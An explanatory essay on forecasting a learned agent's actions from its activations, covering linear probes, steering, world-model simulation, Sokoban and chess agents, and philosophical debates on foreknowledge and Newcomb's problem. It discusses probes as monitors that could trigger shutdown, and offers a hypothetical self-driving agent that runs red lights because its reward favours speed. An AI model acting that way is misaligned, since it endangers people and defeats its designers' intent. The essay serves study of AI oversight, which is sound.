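# Forecasting what a learned agent will do from its internals, without intervening in it

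## What it means to forecast an agent without intervening in it

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, and that learned how to choose through training rather than from rules someone wrote. Examples include a game-playing network trained by trial and reward, and a language model that can search the web or run code. To forecast such an agent is to state, before it acts, what it will do or how probable some action is. "Predicting" would also work, but Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, reserve that word for what a network does whenever it produces an output, which avoids some confusion. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car whose learned controller might run a red light to save travel time.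 A warning a few seconds ahead would let someone step in.

Forecasting an agent's choice is different from intervening in it, but several researchers who predicted a network's choice from its internals went on to change it, sometimes using the same vector. The central question is whether anyone who can forecast an agent's choices must also constrain them. That is partly an old philosophical question about whether an accurate forecast leaves any choice open, and it partly depends on how the forecasting methods work.

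### An agent, its policy and its activations

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that reason in text and then either call a tool or don't. In one case, a user types "play baby Shark" to an assistant whose only tool sets the volume of a speaker. The assistant can call the tool or answer in words. Without intervention, the model (Qwen3-4B, a small open one) replied that it had no way to play the song.

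The assistant's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its actions, or to their probabilities. In the usual notation, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. Here the situation is the user's request, the list of tools and any text the model has written so far. Training encoded this rule in the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the agent runs. To produce a reply, the network passes the input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. The agent's internals are its weights and activations.

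Anyone who holds the policy nearly has a forecast of the agent's very next action, since they can run the network on the present input. The policy alone does not give a forecast of later actions because, as Chung and colleagues point out, those depend on situations that have not arisen yet. Language models add chance, since they normally draw each next word at random from a set of probabilities. The same request can therefore end in a tool call on one run and an apology on another.

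### The linear probe

The simplest instrument for reading a coming action from activations is a linear probe, a small model that turns a list of activations x into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The probe has one weight in w for each number in x, plus an offset b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any score z to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, x = (1, 0.5), and the probe had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 2×1 − 1×0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the forecast is a 73% chance that the assistant calls the tool. For a yes-or-no forecast, the usual cutoff is 0.5. In a real network x has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

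To train such a probe, a researcher collects ordinary runs of the agent. For each run, the researcher saves the activations at one layer and one point in the text, and labels them 1 if the agent went on to call the tool and 0 if it did not. A fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to minimize a penalty called cross-entropy. The agent's own weights do not change. The penalty is −log p when the agent called the tool and −log(1 − p) when it did not, so the penalty for the 73% forecast above is 0.31 if the agent calls the tool and 1.31 if it doesn't. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, and noted that the fitting problem is convex, which means the procedure can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one.

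Activations can help a forecaster even though they contain no more information about the input than the input itself. Each layer is computed from the one before, and processing a signal cannot add information about the original input, but deeper layers put the relevant facts in a form that a simple reader can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as a raw dump of the computer file. The dump holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the image. Activations also depend on the agent's weights, so they can show how this particular agent treats a request, which the request alone doesn't reveal.

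A probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target, or something that later layers ignore. Such a probe can still be used for forecasting while the correlation holds, but it may fail on inputs unlike those it was fitted on.

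### Four sources of a forecast

An agent's internals are only one source of evidence for a forecast. The easiest to obtain is past behaviour, which requires no access to the network. If an agent has failed nine of its last ten attempts at a programming task, 0.9 is a sensible estimate of the probability that it fails the next one. Past behaviour also includes what the agent has done so far in the current run, such as its reasoning trace, the text a language model writes for itself before it answers.

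An agent's internals are everything it computes on the way to an action. How much they give a forecaster to work with depends on the agent. In a network that maps a board position straight to a move, they are activations that someone has to decode. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead in a learned model of its game, also produces candidate lines of play, and the line it has explored most is close to a written plan.

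One can also run the agent, or a copy of it, in a simulated environment and watch what it does. Chung and colleagues let trained agents act for five steps inside a world model, here a network trained to imitate the environment. If the imitation were perfect, the simulation would show what the agent will do, but in a poor one the agent may reach situations it never met in training and behave oddly. A language model reasoning on its own writes most of its own input, so resampling can replace the world model. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) cut a response off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from there. If seven of the ten endings comply with a request, the estimated probability of complying is 0.7.

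The remaining basis for a forecast is the agent's goals and incentives. Someone who knows that the car's training rewarded short trips and didn't penalize driving through red lights can suspect what it will do without inspecting the network or running it. This assumes that training gave the agent the goal its reward suggests and that the agent is competent enough to pursue it, and either assumption can be wrong.

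Real forecasters mix these sources. MuZero's plan is both an internal state and a simulation that the agent ran itself. The forecaster that Levy and colleagues built starts as a copy of the agent's weights but reads only the text of one run. The sources are still worth distinguishing because they require different access (a log, live activations, a runnable copy, knowledge of the training) and fail for different reasons.

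### Three places where intervention can enter

An intervention sets some part of a system to a chosen value instead of letting the system determine it. The plainest case is steering, which changes an agent's activations as it runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that preceded tool calls, subtracted the average of those that preceded no call, and added a multiple of the difference back into the running network. Under strong steering, the assistant that had declined to play "baby Shark" reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Barez and colleagues note that a trained probe's weight vector can also serve as the steering vector, so the same vector w can be used to measure a tendency or to change it.

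Someone building or computing a forecast can also intervene on an offline copy of the model. To learn how much an answer depended on each part of a prompt, Levy and colleagues deleted one part at a time, ran the model ten times on each edited version, and used the results as training labels for their forecaster. Once trained, the forecaster needs only a single ordinary run. Researchers make similar edits to activations to test whether a network uses the information a probe detects. They erase the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Plain resampling hardly counts as intervention, even on the copy, because nothing is edited and the copy just continues from a point the model had reached by itself.

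Intervention can also enter through what people do with the forecast. Chung and colleagues mention interrupting a deployed agent as a last resort, and they worry about false alarms that would shut down an agent that was going to behave well. In Kortukov and colleagues' method, the model drafts several candidates for its next sentence, a probe scores each one by the behaviour likely to follow, and the program keeps the candidate with the best score. The forecast then steers the outcome, even though nobody edits an activation. Similarly, if developers penalise a network during training for what a probe reads in it, the probe helps shape the policy it was supposed to measure. Alain and Bengio explicitly prevent this by letting no training signal flow from the probe back into the network.

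Forecasting an agent without intervening means making no change to the running agent. It also means not using the forecast in ways that affect the agent, such as telling it the forecast, removing one of its options or retraining it. Experiments on an offline copy are allowed, provided nothing from them reaches the running agent. An operator who reads the forecast and asks a colleague to stay late has not intervened. A forecast is undisclosed if it neither reaches the agent nor changes its situation or training.

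A person who can read a network's activations can often write to them as well, so the ability to forecast an agent tends to come with the ability to constrain it. Someone could object that this makes our definition of forecasting without intervening too lenient, but merely being able to change the activations doesn't alter what the agent does.

### What a forecast has to pass

A forecast must use only information that was available before the act, but it can be computed afterwards unless it is meant as a live warning. Esakkiraja and colleagues recorded complete runs and then recovered the early activations. This is legitimate because in these networks the activations at any point in the text depend only on the text up to that point. The condition excludes probes that only recognise a behaviour once it has been written, and Kortukov and colleagues found that probes fitted to finished answers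 were noticeably worse at forecasting.

Researchers must also score a probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit pure noise in a few hundred examples. Kortukov and colleagues fitted their probe on one set of 100 examples and scored it on another. Esakkiraja and colleagues used cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for scoring. As a further check, Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

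Three measures of success recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecast action was the action taken.
- Mean absolute error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual one, so a forecast of 0.73 for something that happens in six of ten reruns is off by 0.13.
- AUROC is the probability that the forecaster gives a higher score to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it did not, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance.

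Any of these metrics can make a forecaster look better than it is. If an agent calls a tool in 90% of cases, a forecaster that always predicts a tool call is 90% accurate. AUROC avoids this problem, but it depends only on how the forecaster ranks cases, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

The hardest requirement, and the one most often skipped, is to beat a forecast made from the input alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A forecaster that ignores the runs could assign a failure probability of 0.1 to every attempt at the first task and 0.9 to every attempt at the second. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives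 100 pairs. The forecaster ranks 81 of them correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. That score comes entirely from knowing which task is harder, because within either task every attempt gets the same probability and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A probe on activations needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the input. Chung and colleagues give their baseline only the current state and action. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when a language model should speak up or abstain, compares its probes with a text-only baseline and finds a large gap in one setting (0.997 against 0.621).

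The comparison depends heavily on how strong the text-only baseline is. A crude text classifier may miss things in a prompt that any capable reader would catch, and the probe then gets credit for them. A stronger baseline is a different language model reading the same prompt. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) reports a similar test, though it forecast a model's average activation over its coming answer rather than an action. The forecasts were almost as accurate from another model's activations as from the model's own. At least some of a probe's apparent success at reading an agent's intentions may therefore come from information that a careful reader could find in the prompt.

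## Does an accurate forecast limit what the agent can choose?

Suppose a researcher reads the assistant's activations, writes "it will call the tool" on a slip of paper and puts the slip in a drawer. Nobody acts on the slip and the assistant never learns of it. A minute later the assistant calls the tool. Many people feel that if the researcher was bound to be right, then the assistant had no choice. Philosophers have argued over this for about sixteen centuries, mostly with God as the forecaster and a person as the agent. For an undisclosed forecast, their arguments support a fairly clear answer, which is that the forecast takes no option away. Whatever made the forecast possible might do so, and that dispute is much harder. (An agent that hears its own forecast can react to it, which raises separate problems.)

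The argument is only about whether a forecast removes options that the agent would otherwise have had, so it doesn't require that software can have free will.

### Two places to put "must"

Augustine stated the worry in *On Free Choice of the Will* (quoted in Encyclopedia.com's *Foreknowledge and Freedom, Theological Problem of*). If God foreknows that someone will sin, then the sin is necessary, and the person's will has no choice in the matter. The same worry arises when a human has the foreknowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, a man's wife knows today that he will choose tea over coffee at breakfast tomorrow, and it seems to follow that he can't choose coffee.

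The inference fails because ordinary English puts words like "must" in a misleading place. Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, uses his brother Paul as an example. Anyone with two sons and a daughter must have at least one son. Paul has two sons and a daughter, but it doesn't follow that he had to have a son, because he could have had no children. The link between the two statements is necessary, but the argument treats the second statement as necessary by itself.

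Logicians write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if ... then". Let K stand for "someone has correctly forecast that she will do A", and let A stand for "she does A". The following two claims sound alike in English:

□(K → A)

K → □A

The first claim is trivially true, since a forecast of A is correct only if she does A. The second claim is that once someone has made a correct forecast, there are no possible circumstances in which she does anything else. The first claim doesn't support the second. If the man had chosen coffee, his wife would either have expected coffee or been wrong about the tea, and nothing would have stopped him in either case. The Internet Encyclopedia article compares this to learning about the past. We discovered that dinosaurs lived in what is now South Dakota, but our discovery didn't force them to live there.

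### A forecaster that cannot be wrong

A better version of the argument avoids this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) sets it out with the example of answering a telephone, and in simplified form it runs:

1. Yesterday an infallible forecaster believed that a woman would answer her phone at nine tomorrow.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what the forecaster believed yesterday.
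3. Necessarily, if an infallible forecaster believed that she would answer, she will answer.
4. So nobody can now do anything about her answering.

If acting freely requires being able to do otherwise, she won't answer freely. Philosophers broadly agree that this argument, or one close to it, is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. The step to line 4 uses a principle that few people have disputed, that whatever follows necessarily from something beyond our control is also beyond our control.

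The argument depends on the word "infallible", which means that the forecaster's belief could not be false. Ordinary knowledge of the future is weaker. Someone who knows on good evidence when term begins has a true belief, but events could still have proved it wrong. The same is true of a forecaster with a perfect record over a million cases, because the record doesn't show that it could not have missed, as line 3 requires. A forecaster that is right 99% of the time doesn't remove 99% of a choice either, because no step of the argument uses an accuracy rate.

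No probe is close to infallible. An exact copy of the agent comes closer, so it is a better test case for whether an accurate forecast limits what the agent can choose.

### Running a copy in another room

Suppose a deterministic program, one whose code and input fully determine its output, will run in room A at one o'clock. At noon, an engineer runs an exact copy in room B on the same input. If the program draws random numbers, she gives the copy the same seed, the value used to start generating them. She records that the copy calls the tool. Barring a hardware fault, the program in room A will call the tool too.

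If the engineer changes her forecast from "call" to "no call", the program in room A still calls the tool and her forecast is wrong. If she edits the copy in room B so that it declines, only the forecast changes. Room A would have produced the same output even if she had skipped the noon run. But if she changes the request that goes to both rooms, both outputs may change.

The agent's state (its weights and its input) separately causes the forecast and the action, which is why they match. The forecast does not affect the action.

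The same is true of a forecaster that makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant calls its tool in 60 of 100 cases, and a probe correctly forecasts 90% of the calls and 90% of the non-calls. The probe then forecasts a call 58 times and is right in 54 of them, so a forecast of "call" is strong evidence that the assistant will call the tool, correct about 93% of the time. If the display were rigged to always show "call", the assistant would still call the tool in only 60 cases, because the display doesn't influence it.

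An accurate forecast doesn't make an agent's deliberation pointless. In the example of the two rooms, the forecast is accurate because the copy reached "call" by working through the request, as the program in room A will also have to do. If someone deleted the code that does this, the output might well be different. The forecast therefore doesn't support the conclusion of an argument Aristotle considered, that planning for tomorrow's sea battle is pointless if its outcome is already true.

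### What determinism takes away

An incompatibilist thinks that free will and determinism can't both exist. They will accept all of this and still object that, even if the slip of paper is harmless, the code and the input had settled the action by noon, so the program couldn't have done anything else at one o'clock.

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known statement of this view. Write Np for "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Let P be a complete description of the world in the distant past and L the laws of nature. The argument is then:

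N(P and L)

□((P and L) → A)

Therefore NA

Nobody has a choice about the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the two together guarantee that she does A, so nobody, including her, has a choice about whether she does A. Van Inwagen's original rule for the last step, β, had N in place of □ in the second line. Thomas McKay and David Johnson, among others, found counterexamples to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the version with □ appears to have none.

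The forecast doesn't appear in any of these lines. If the argument is sound, no agent in a deterministic world ever has an alternative, whether or not anyone forecasts its actions. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world, reply that an agent can do otherwise in the sense that matters even when its action has sufficient causes. In one familiar version, it is enough that the agent would have acted differently if its reasons had been different. Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, and forecasting the agent's actions doesn't support either side.

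Incompatibilists are right that a very accurate forecast of an action from a much earlier state is some evidence that the earlier state had already settled the action, but the evidence is fairly weak. It is easy to forecast that someone who loathes coffee won't drink it at breakfast, whether or not determinism is true, and a deterministic program can be too complicated to forecast in practice.

### Forecasting and preventing

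In 1969, Harry Frankfurt attacked a different part of the argument, the principle that people act freely only if they could have done otherwise. In a standard version of his case, a neurosurgeon called Black wants Smith dead and knows that Jones does too. Black puts a device in Jones's brain that will make her decide to kill Smith if it detects signs that she is about to decide against it. It detects none, and Jones decides on her own to kill him and does. Frankfurt and most other philosophers hold her responsible, even though she seemingly couldn't have done anything else.

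Black's device forecasts Jones's decision from an earlier sign and stands ready to override that decision. Only the override takes away an option, even though it never fires. If Black removes the override and leaves the monitor running, everything happens exactly as before. But if Jones had wavered, Smith would have lived with only the monitor in place, and would have died anyway with the override.

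An operator who will shut an agent down whenever a probe forecasts a certain action also constrains the agent as soon as that policy is in place, even on days when the probe doesn't forecast that action. Logging the forecasts without using them to stop anything doesn't constrain the agent.

David Widerker, one of Frankfurt's critics, asked whether the early sign settles what Jones will decide. If it does, her decision was determined, and a libertarian (who believes that people have free will and that free choices are undetermined) won't agree that she is responsible. If it doesn't, she could still have changed her mind after the sign kept Black's device from intervening, so she had an alternative. The same dilemma applies to any forecast from an early sign. If the sign settles the action, the incompatibilist's objection is to whatever settled it rather than to the forecast. If the sign leaves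 the action open, the forecast can turn out wrong.

David Hunt argues that even an infallible forecast would leave a person free. Even if the forecast ruled out every alternative, it would have played no part in why she acted, and without it she would have done the same thing for the same reasons. On his view, the principle that freedom requires alternatives is false in such a case. That is plausible if freedom depends on where an action comes from, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks freedom consists in having more than one option.

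### Newcomb's problem and the last-second switch

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast affects the agent's own payoff. Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, and Schmidtz and Wright describe it in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A player faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Because the forecast changes what she can win, it isn't fully undisclosed. But its content stays hidden until she has chosen, so it can't influence which boxes she takes.

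If the predictor is right 90% of the time, players who take one box average $900,000 and players who take both average $101,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them, so it recommends one box. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would bring about. It recommends both boxes, because the choice can't change whether the million is there, and taking both adds $1,000 either way. *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

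Some people reject the set-up of Newcomb's problem. They say a free player could act like a one-boxer for years and then take both boxes at the last second. They argue that if the predictor reliably catches players who try this, those players can't really switch, and it is confused to ask what they should choose.

In Newcomb's problem, a player who switches to taking both boxes at the last second usually does so because of something that was already true of her. She may have planned to switch, or she may be the kind of person who finds the case for two boxes irresistible once she is standing in front of them. A good enough predictor detects this and predicts that she will take both. Reliable prediction therefore requires only that switches have causes the predictor can detect in advance. The predictor would do badly against a player who decided by tossing a coin after the prediction was made,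 and the usual fix is to have it leave the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to do that.

The objection is harder to dismiss when the player is trying to be unpredictable. If she has a lot of money riding on her choice and the predictor still calls it nine times in ten, she can't reliably beat the predictor, but she is still free to take either option. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), discusses a case called Death in Damascus, which comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which one she will choose and is waiting there. Nothing stops her from going to either city, but she can't reliably avoid Death because she doesn't know which city Death is in.

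The only remaining objection is the incompatibilist's, that the player may never have been free because her earlier state determined everything she did, including her last-second change of mind. If so, she would have been just as unfree without a predictor.

### Deterministic twins

In one case, the forecast seems to depend on the agent's choice, rather than the reverse. Two perfect copies of a deterministic AI system run in sealed rooms far apart and receive the same inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000. Because they are identical, they make the same choice, so either both end up with $1 million or both end up with $1,000.

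Causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000, because nothing in one room can affect the other, and taking the money leaves the system $1,000 richer whatever the twin does. This looks crazy to many people, since twins that reason this way always end up with $1,000 each.

If one twin instead runs on Monday and the other on Friday, and neither can tell which day it is, Monday's twin becomes a predictor of Friday's. If Friday's twin sends the million, Monday's twin sent it too. People who think Friday's twin should send the money sometimes describe this as a kind of control over the past. They mean that Friday's twin, by choosing, settles what was true about Monday all along, without changing anything that happened then, much as any agent in a deterministic world settles a future that was already fixed.

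Causal decision theorists reply that this confuses controlling what one believes with controlling what is true. Gallow makes the point with a simpler example. A chooser can take the left box or the right box. Each box holds $100 if an accurate predictor expected the chooser to take the left one, and $10 if it expected the right. Leaning left is evidence that the boxes hold $100, but it doesn't add money to them. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think it absurd to pay $90 to take the left one rather than the right, whether each held $100 or $10.

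This reply is persuasive about the boxes, but it doesn't transfer neatly to the twins. Someone who saw that Monday's twin sent the million would know that Friday's twin will send it too, so there would be no decision left to advise on. This suggests another reply, that only one outcome was ever consistent with the code. Once we know what the code does, asking what the twin would get by doing otherwise assumes a contradiction.

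Logical decision theory offers a different account. *Newcomb's Problem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, treats the output of the agent's algorithm as a logical fact that affects both the prediction and the decision. Two calculators will both show 391 for 17 × 23 even though neither influences the other. On this view, Friday's twin repeats Monday's calculation without affecting Monday's result, and an agent should choose as if it were choosing the result of that calculation.

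These accounts disagree about what the twin should do, but none of them implies that Monday's output forces Friday's. On the causal account, the shared code and inputs produce both outputs. On the others, Monday's output depends on the choice, or on the calculation that makes up the choice. If anything, the agent has more influence over its forecast in the twin case than one would expect.

### Knowledge that comes from the future

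Part of the old argument's appeal may come from picturing a forecaster who sees the future directly. Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs caused by the future events they are about, as when a time traveller returns with a report. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't qualify, because that belief comes from past winters.

We can tell the two apart by supposing that something outside the agent stops the action at the last moment. If the power fails in room A at 12:59, the engineer's slip still has "call" written on it, but is now wrong. If the tool call had caused the slip, then without the call the drawer might be empty.

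Foreknowledge in this sense raises problems that forecasting doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank alarm that sends its signal back in time, so that the police are already on their way before the teller has pressed the button. Some philosophers say the teller can still choose not to press it, because the past is fixed only where it doesn't depend on what we do later. Here it does depend on that, since the police are on their way because the teller is going to press the button. Patrick Todd replies with a case in which God, knowing what someone will do tomorrow, punished her for it yesterday. The punishment depends on tomorrow's act, yet it seems completely fixed. Zagzebski (2025), in *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, traces the whole difficulty to a confused idea of the necessity of the past, and arrives at a version of the argument that involves neither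 foreknowledge nor free will.

A researcher who reads a network's activations doesn't need to resolve whether an accurate forecast limits what the agent can choose. The input and the weights produce the activations before the agent acts, so a forecast based on them has ordinary causes and can be wrong.

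## Forecasting the moves of game-playing agents

Games are a good place to start measuring how often forecasts from internals are wrong, because the rules don't change and the agent's moves are unambiguous. In 2024, Chung and colleagues made an early systematic comparison. They trained four kinds of agent on the same puzzle game, then measured how well a separate network could forecast each agent's behavior, with and without access to what the agent had computed.

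### Sokoban and the four agents

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. A level can have several solutions, so an observer who can solve it still doesn't know which route a particular agent will take.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the forecaster reads |
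|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Runs 100 simulations in a learned model of the game, then plays the move it explored most | The most explored line of play |
| Thinker | Also has a learned model, but learns through training how to use it | Every line it tried, plus a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no model of the game, but runs several rounds of computation before each move | The network's hidden state after each round |
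| IMPALA | Has no model of the game and shows no sign of planning | The last convolutional (image-processing) layer |

DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It has no built-in planner, but it plays Sokoban well and improves when given more time to compute, so its inventors suspected that it had learned to plan.

The forecaster was a fairly large network, much more capable than a linear probe. Chung and colleagues trained it on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on 10,000 others. The baseline version received the current board and the agent's current action, and the full version also received the agent's internals. The agents always played their most probable move, so their choices involved no randomness.

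The forecaster had to predict the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. It also had to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen empty square within five steps. The researchers painted this square blue, which had no effect on the game.

With 50,000 training moves, the baseline correctly forecast all of MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan raised this to 87%. If errors at different steps were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from 83% to 97%. The gain for Thinker was similar. MuZero mostly follows its plan, but it searches again at every step and sometimes picks a different move.

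The internals of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement in forecasting actions. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations might have helped because they contain a plan, or just because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw picture. The second explanation seems more likely for IMPALA, since there is little reason to think it has a plan.

### Why the blue square was hard to forecast

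The internals of DRC and IMPALA didn't improve forecasts about the blue square. Chung and colleagues think this is because standing on the square brings no reward or penalty, so training didn't push these networks to keep track of it. A follow-up test partly supports this. When the forecaster used several of IMPALA's layers instead of only the last, its forecasts of the event got slightly better, probably because the earlier layers still encoded the square's location.

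This can't be the whole explanation, because the forecaster's input also included the board, with the blue square. If the activations had revealed the agent's route, the forecaster could have checked whether the route crossed the square. The activations of DRC and IMPALA probably didn't contain enough information about the route for this to work.

MuZero's and Thinker's plans did help with the blue square, but partly because of how the researchers trained the world models. They added a penalty for any difference between the predicted board and the real one, which made the models keep track of everything on the board, whether or not it affected the reward. The researchers didn't need to know in advance which event someone would want to forecast. Without a step like this, the layers someone wants to read may lack information about whatever the designers left out of the reward. If nobody penalised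 the self-driving car for running red lights, its later layers may contain little information about traffic lights.

### Simulating the agent in a learned world model

Chung and colleagues also tried forecasting DRC and IMPALA by simulation. They trained a world model alongside each agent, which the agent never used, and gave the forecaster a record of the agent's next five steps as simulated in that model.

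Simulation worked very well. Forecasts of DRC and IMPALA from simulation were better than forecasts of MuZero and Thinker from their plans, both for actions and for the blue square. The world model was nearly perfect and the agents were deterministic, so the simulation was almost the same as running the real game ahead of time. The researchers didn't simulate MuZero or Thinker because these agents would have to plan inside the simulation, and the world model would then need to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five.

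They then made the world model worse in three ways:

- They shrank the network, and its predicted boards showed the agent pushing a box through a wall.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing. The model couldn't represent chance, so the agent gradually faded from the predicted pictures.
- They displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position, and it vanished from the predictions altogether.

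In these conditions, action forecasts made from plans generally lost less accuracy than those made from simulation. Results for the blue square were mixed.

Chung and colleagues' explanation is that MuZero's search mainly needs good estimates of reward and value, so it can produce a sensible plan even when the predicted boards are poor, whereas a simulated agent has to react to those boards. Another likely reason is that MuZero acts on the same flawed model that produced its plan, so even when the model's errors lead to a bad plan, that plan will still be a good forecast of what MuZero does.

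These comparisons all come from one game, and the researchers trained only one agent of each type for each degraded setting. Simulation also requires a model that can produce what the agent normally sees, and a car's camera images are much harder to produce than a Sokoban board.

### Plans in a network without a built-in planner

Chung and colleagues left open whether DRC's activations contain a plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. A model-free agent has no explicit model of its environment.

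The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of an 8×8 board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. They could only fill in the correct answers after the episode had finished, so the probes were forecasting.

DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. A probe for one square therefore needs just 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. Applying the probes to every square produces a map of arrows that usually join up into routes from boxes to targets.

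Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe could be very accurate by always giving it. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five answers, so "never" counts no more than "left". The probes scored far higher on this measure than probes that saw only the board.

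That baseline was weak, however. A linear probe that sees one square, or a 3×3 patch, can't work out a route across a board full of walls. Chung and colleagues' baseline saw the whole board and had a much larger network to process it, so their moderate improvement for DRC is a better guide to what the internals add for a capable observer. (The comparison isn't exact. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for ten times as long, which may have given it a clearer plan.)

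DRC's plan also develops over time. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, it ran 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' forecasts improved over those rounds. In some levels, the arrows first showed an appealing route that didn't work, then switched to a longer one. A forecaster who reads the plan too early will sometimes see one that the agent is about to drop.

All of this evidence comes from reading the agent's activations, but the evidence that DRC acts on its plan comes from experiments in which Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels where the agent would normally take a short route instead of a long one. They then added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared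 with about 30% when they added random vectors of similar size. Interventions to redirect a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

It is less clear whether DRC searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues argue that it does, mainly from examples in which the arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports strong evidence that the same kind of agent uses a plan, but very limited evidence of search and no sign of a mechanism for comparing alternatives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the process in the weights of a Sokoban network. Particular channels of the network's memory store which way a box will move from each square, and learned filters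 extend these paths square by square. Negative activations can also travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. This looks like a simple form of backtracking, and it may be how the network replaces an early plan.

Some agents' behavior can be predicted much further ahead, though less precisely. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that linear decoders could predict a foraging agent's position from its memory with above-chance accuracy as far as 50 to 100 steps ahead. Above-chance accuracy is a weak standard here, because these agents often returned to the origin of the arena's coordinates, and an observer who had noticed this could probably beat chance too.

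### Looking ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines a network with a search program. They switched off the search, leaving a 15-layer network that processes the board once and gives a probability for each legal move. The network alone still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

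They wanted to know whether the network considers later moves while choosing the first. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't, each with a single winning first move. Counting the opponent's reply, the player's next turn is the third move. Leela stores a separate list of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers trained a probe to find the square where the third move would land. If t is the square where the first move lands, the probe gives every other candidate square y the score

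score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The probe found the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The 92% figure has two limitations. The comparison with a random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but it doesn't measure how well a good player could forecast the moves from the board alone. Each puzzle has one best line, and a strong engine could probably find it without access to Leela's internals. Jenner and colleagues also kept only the puzzles Leela solved, and a forecaster watching a live game wouldn't know in advance which positions Leela would solve.

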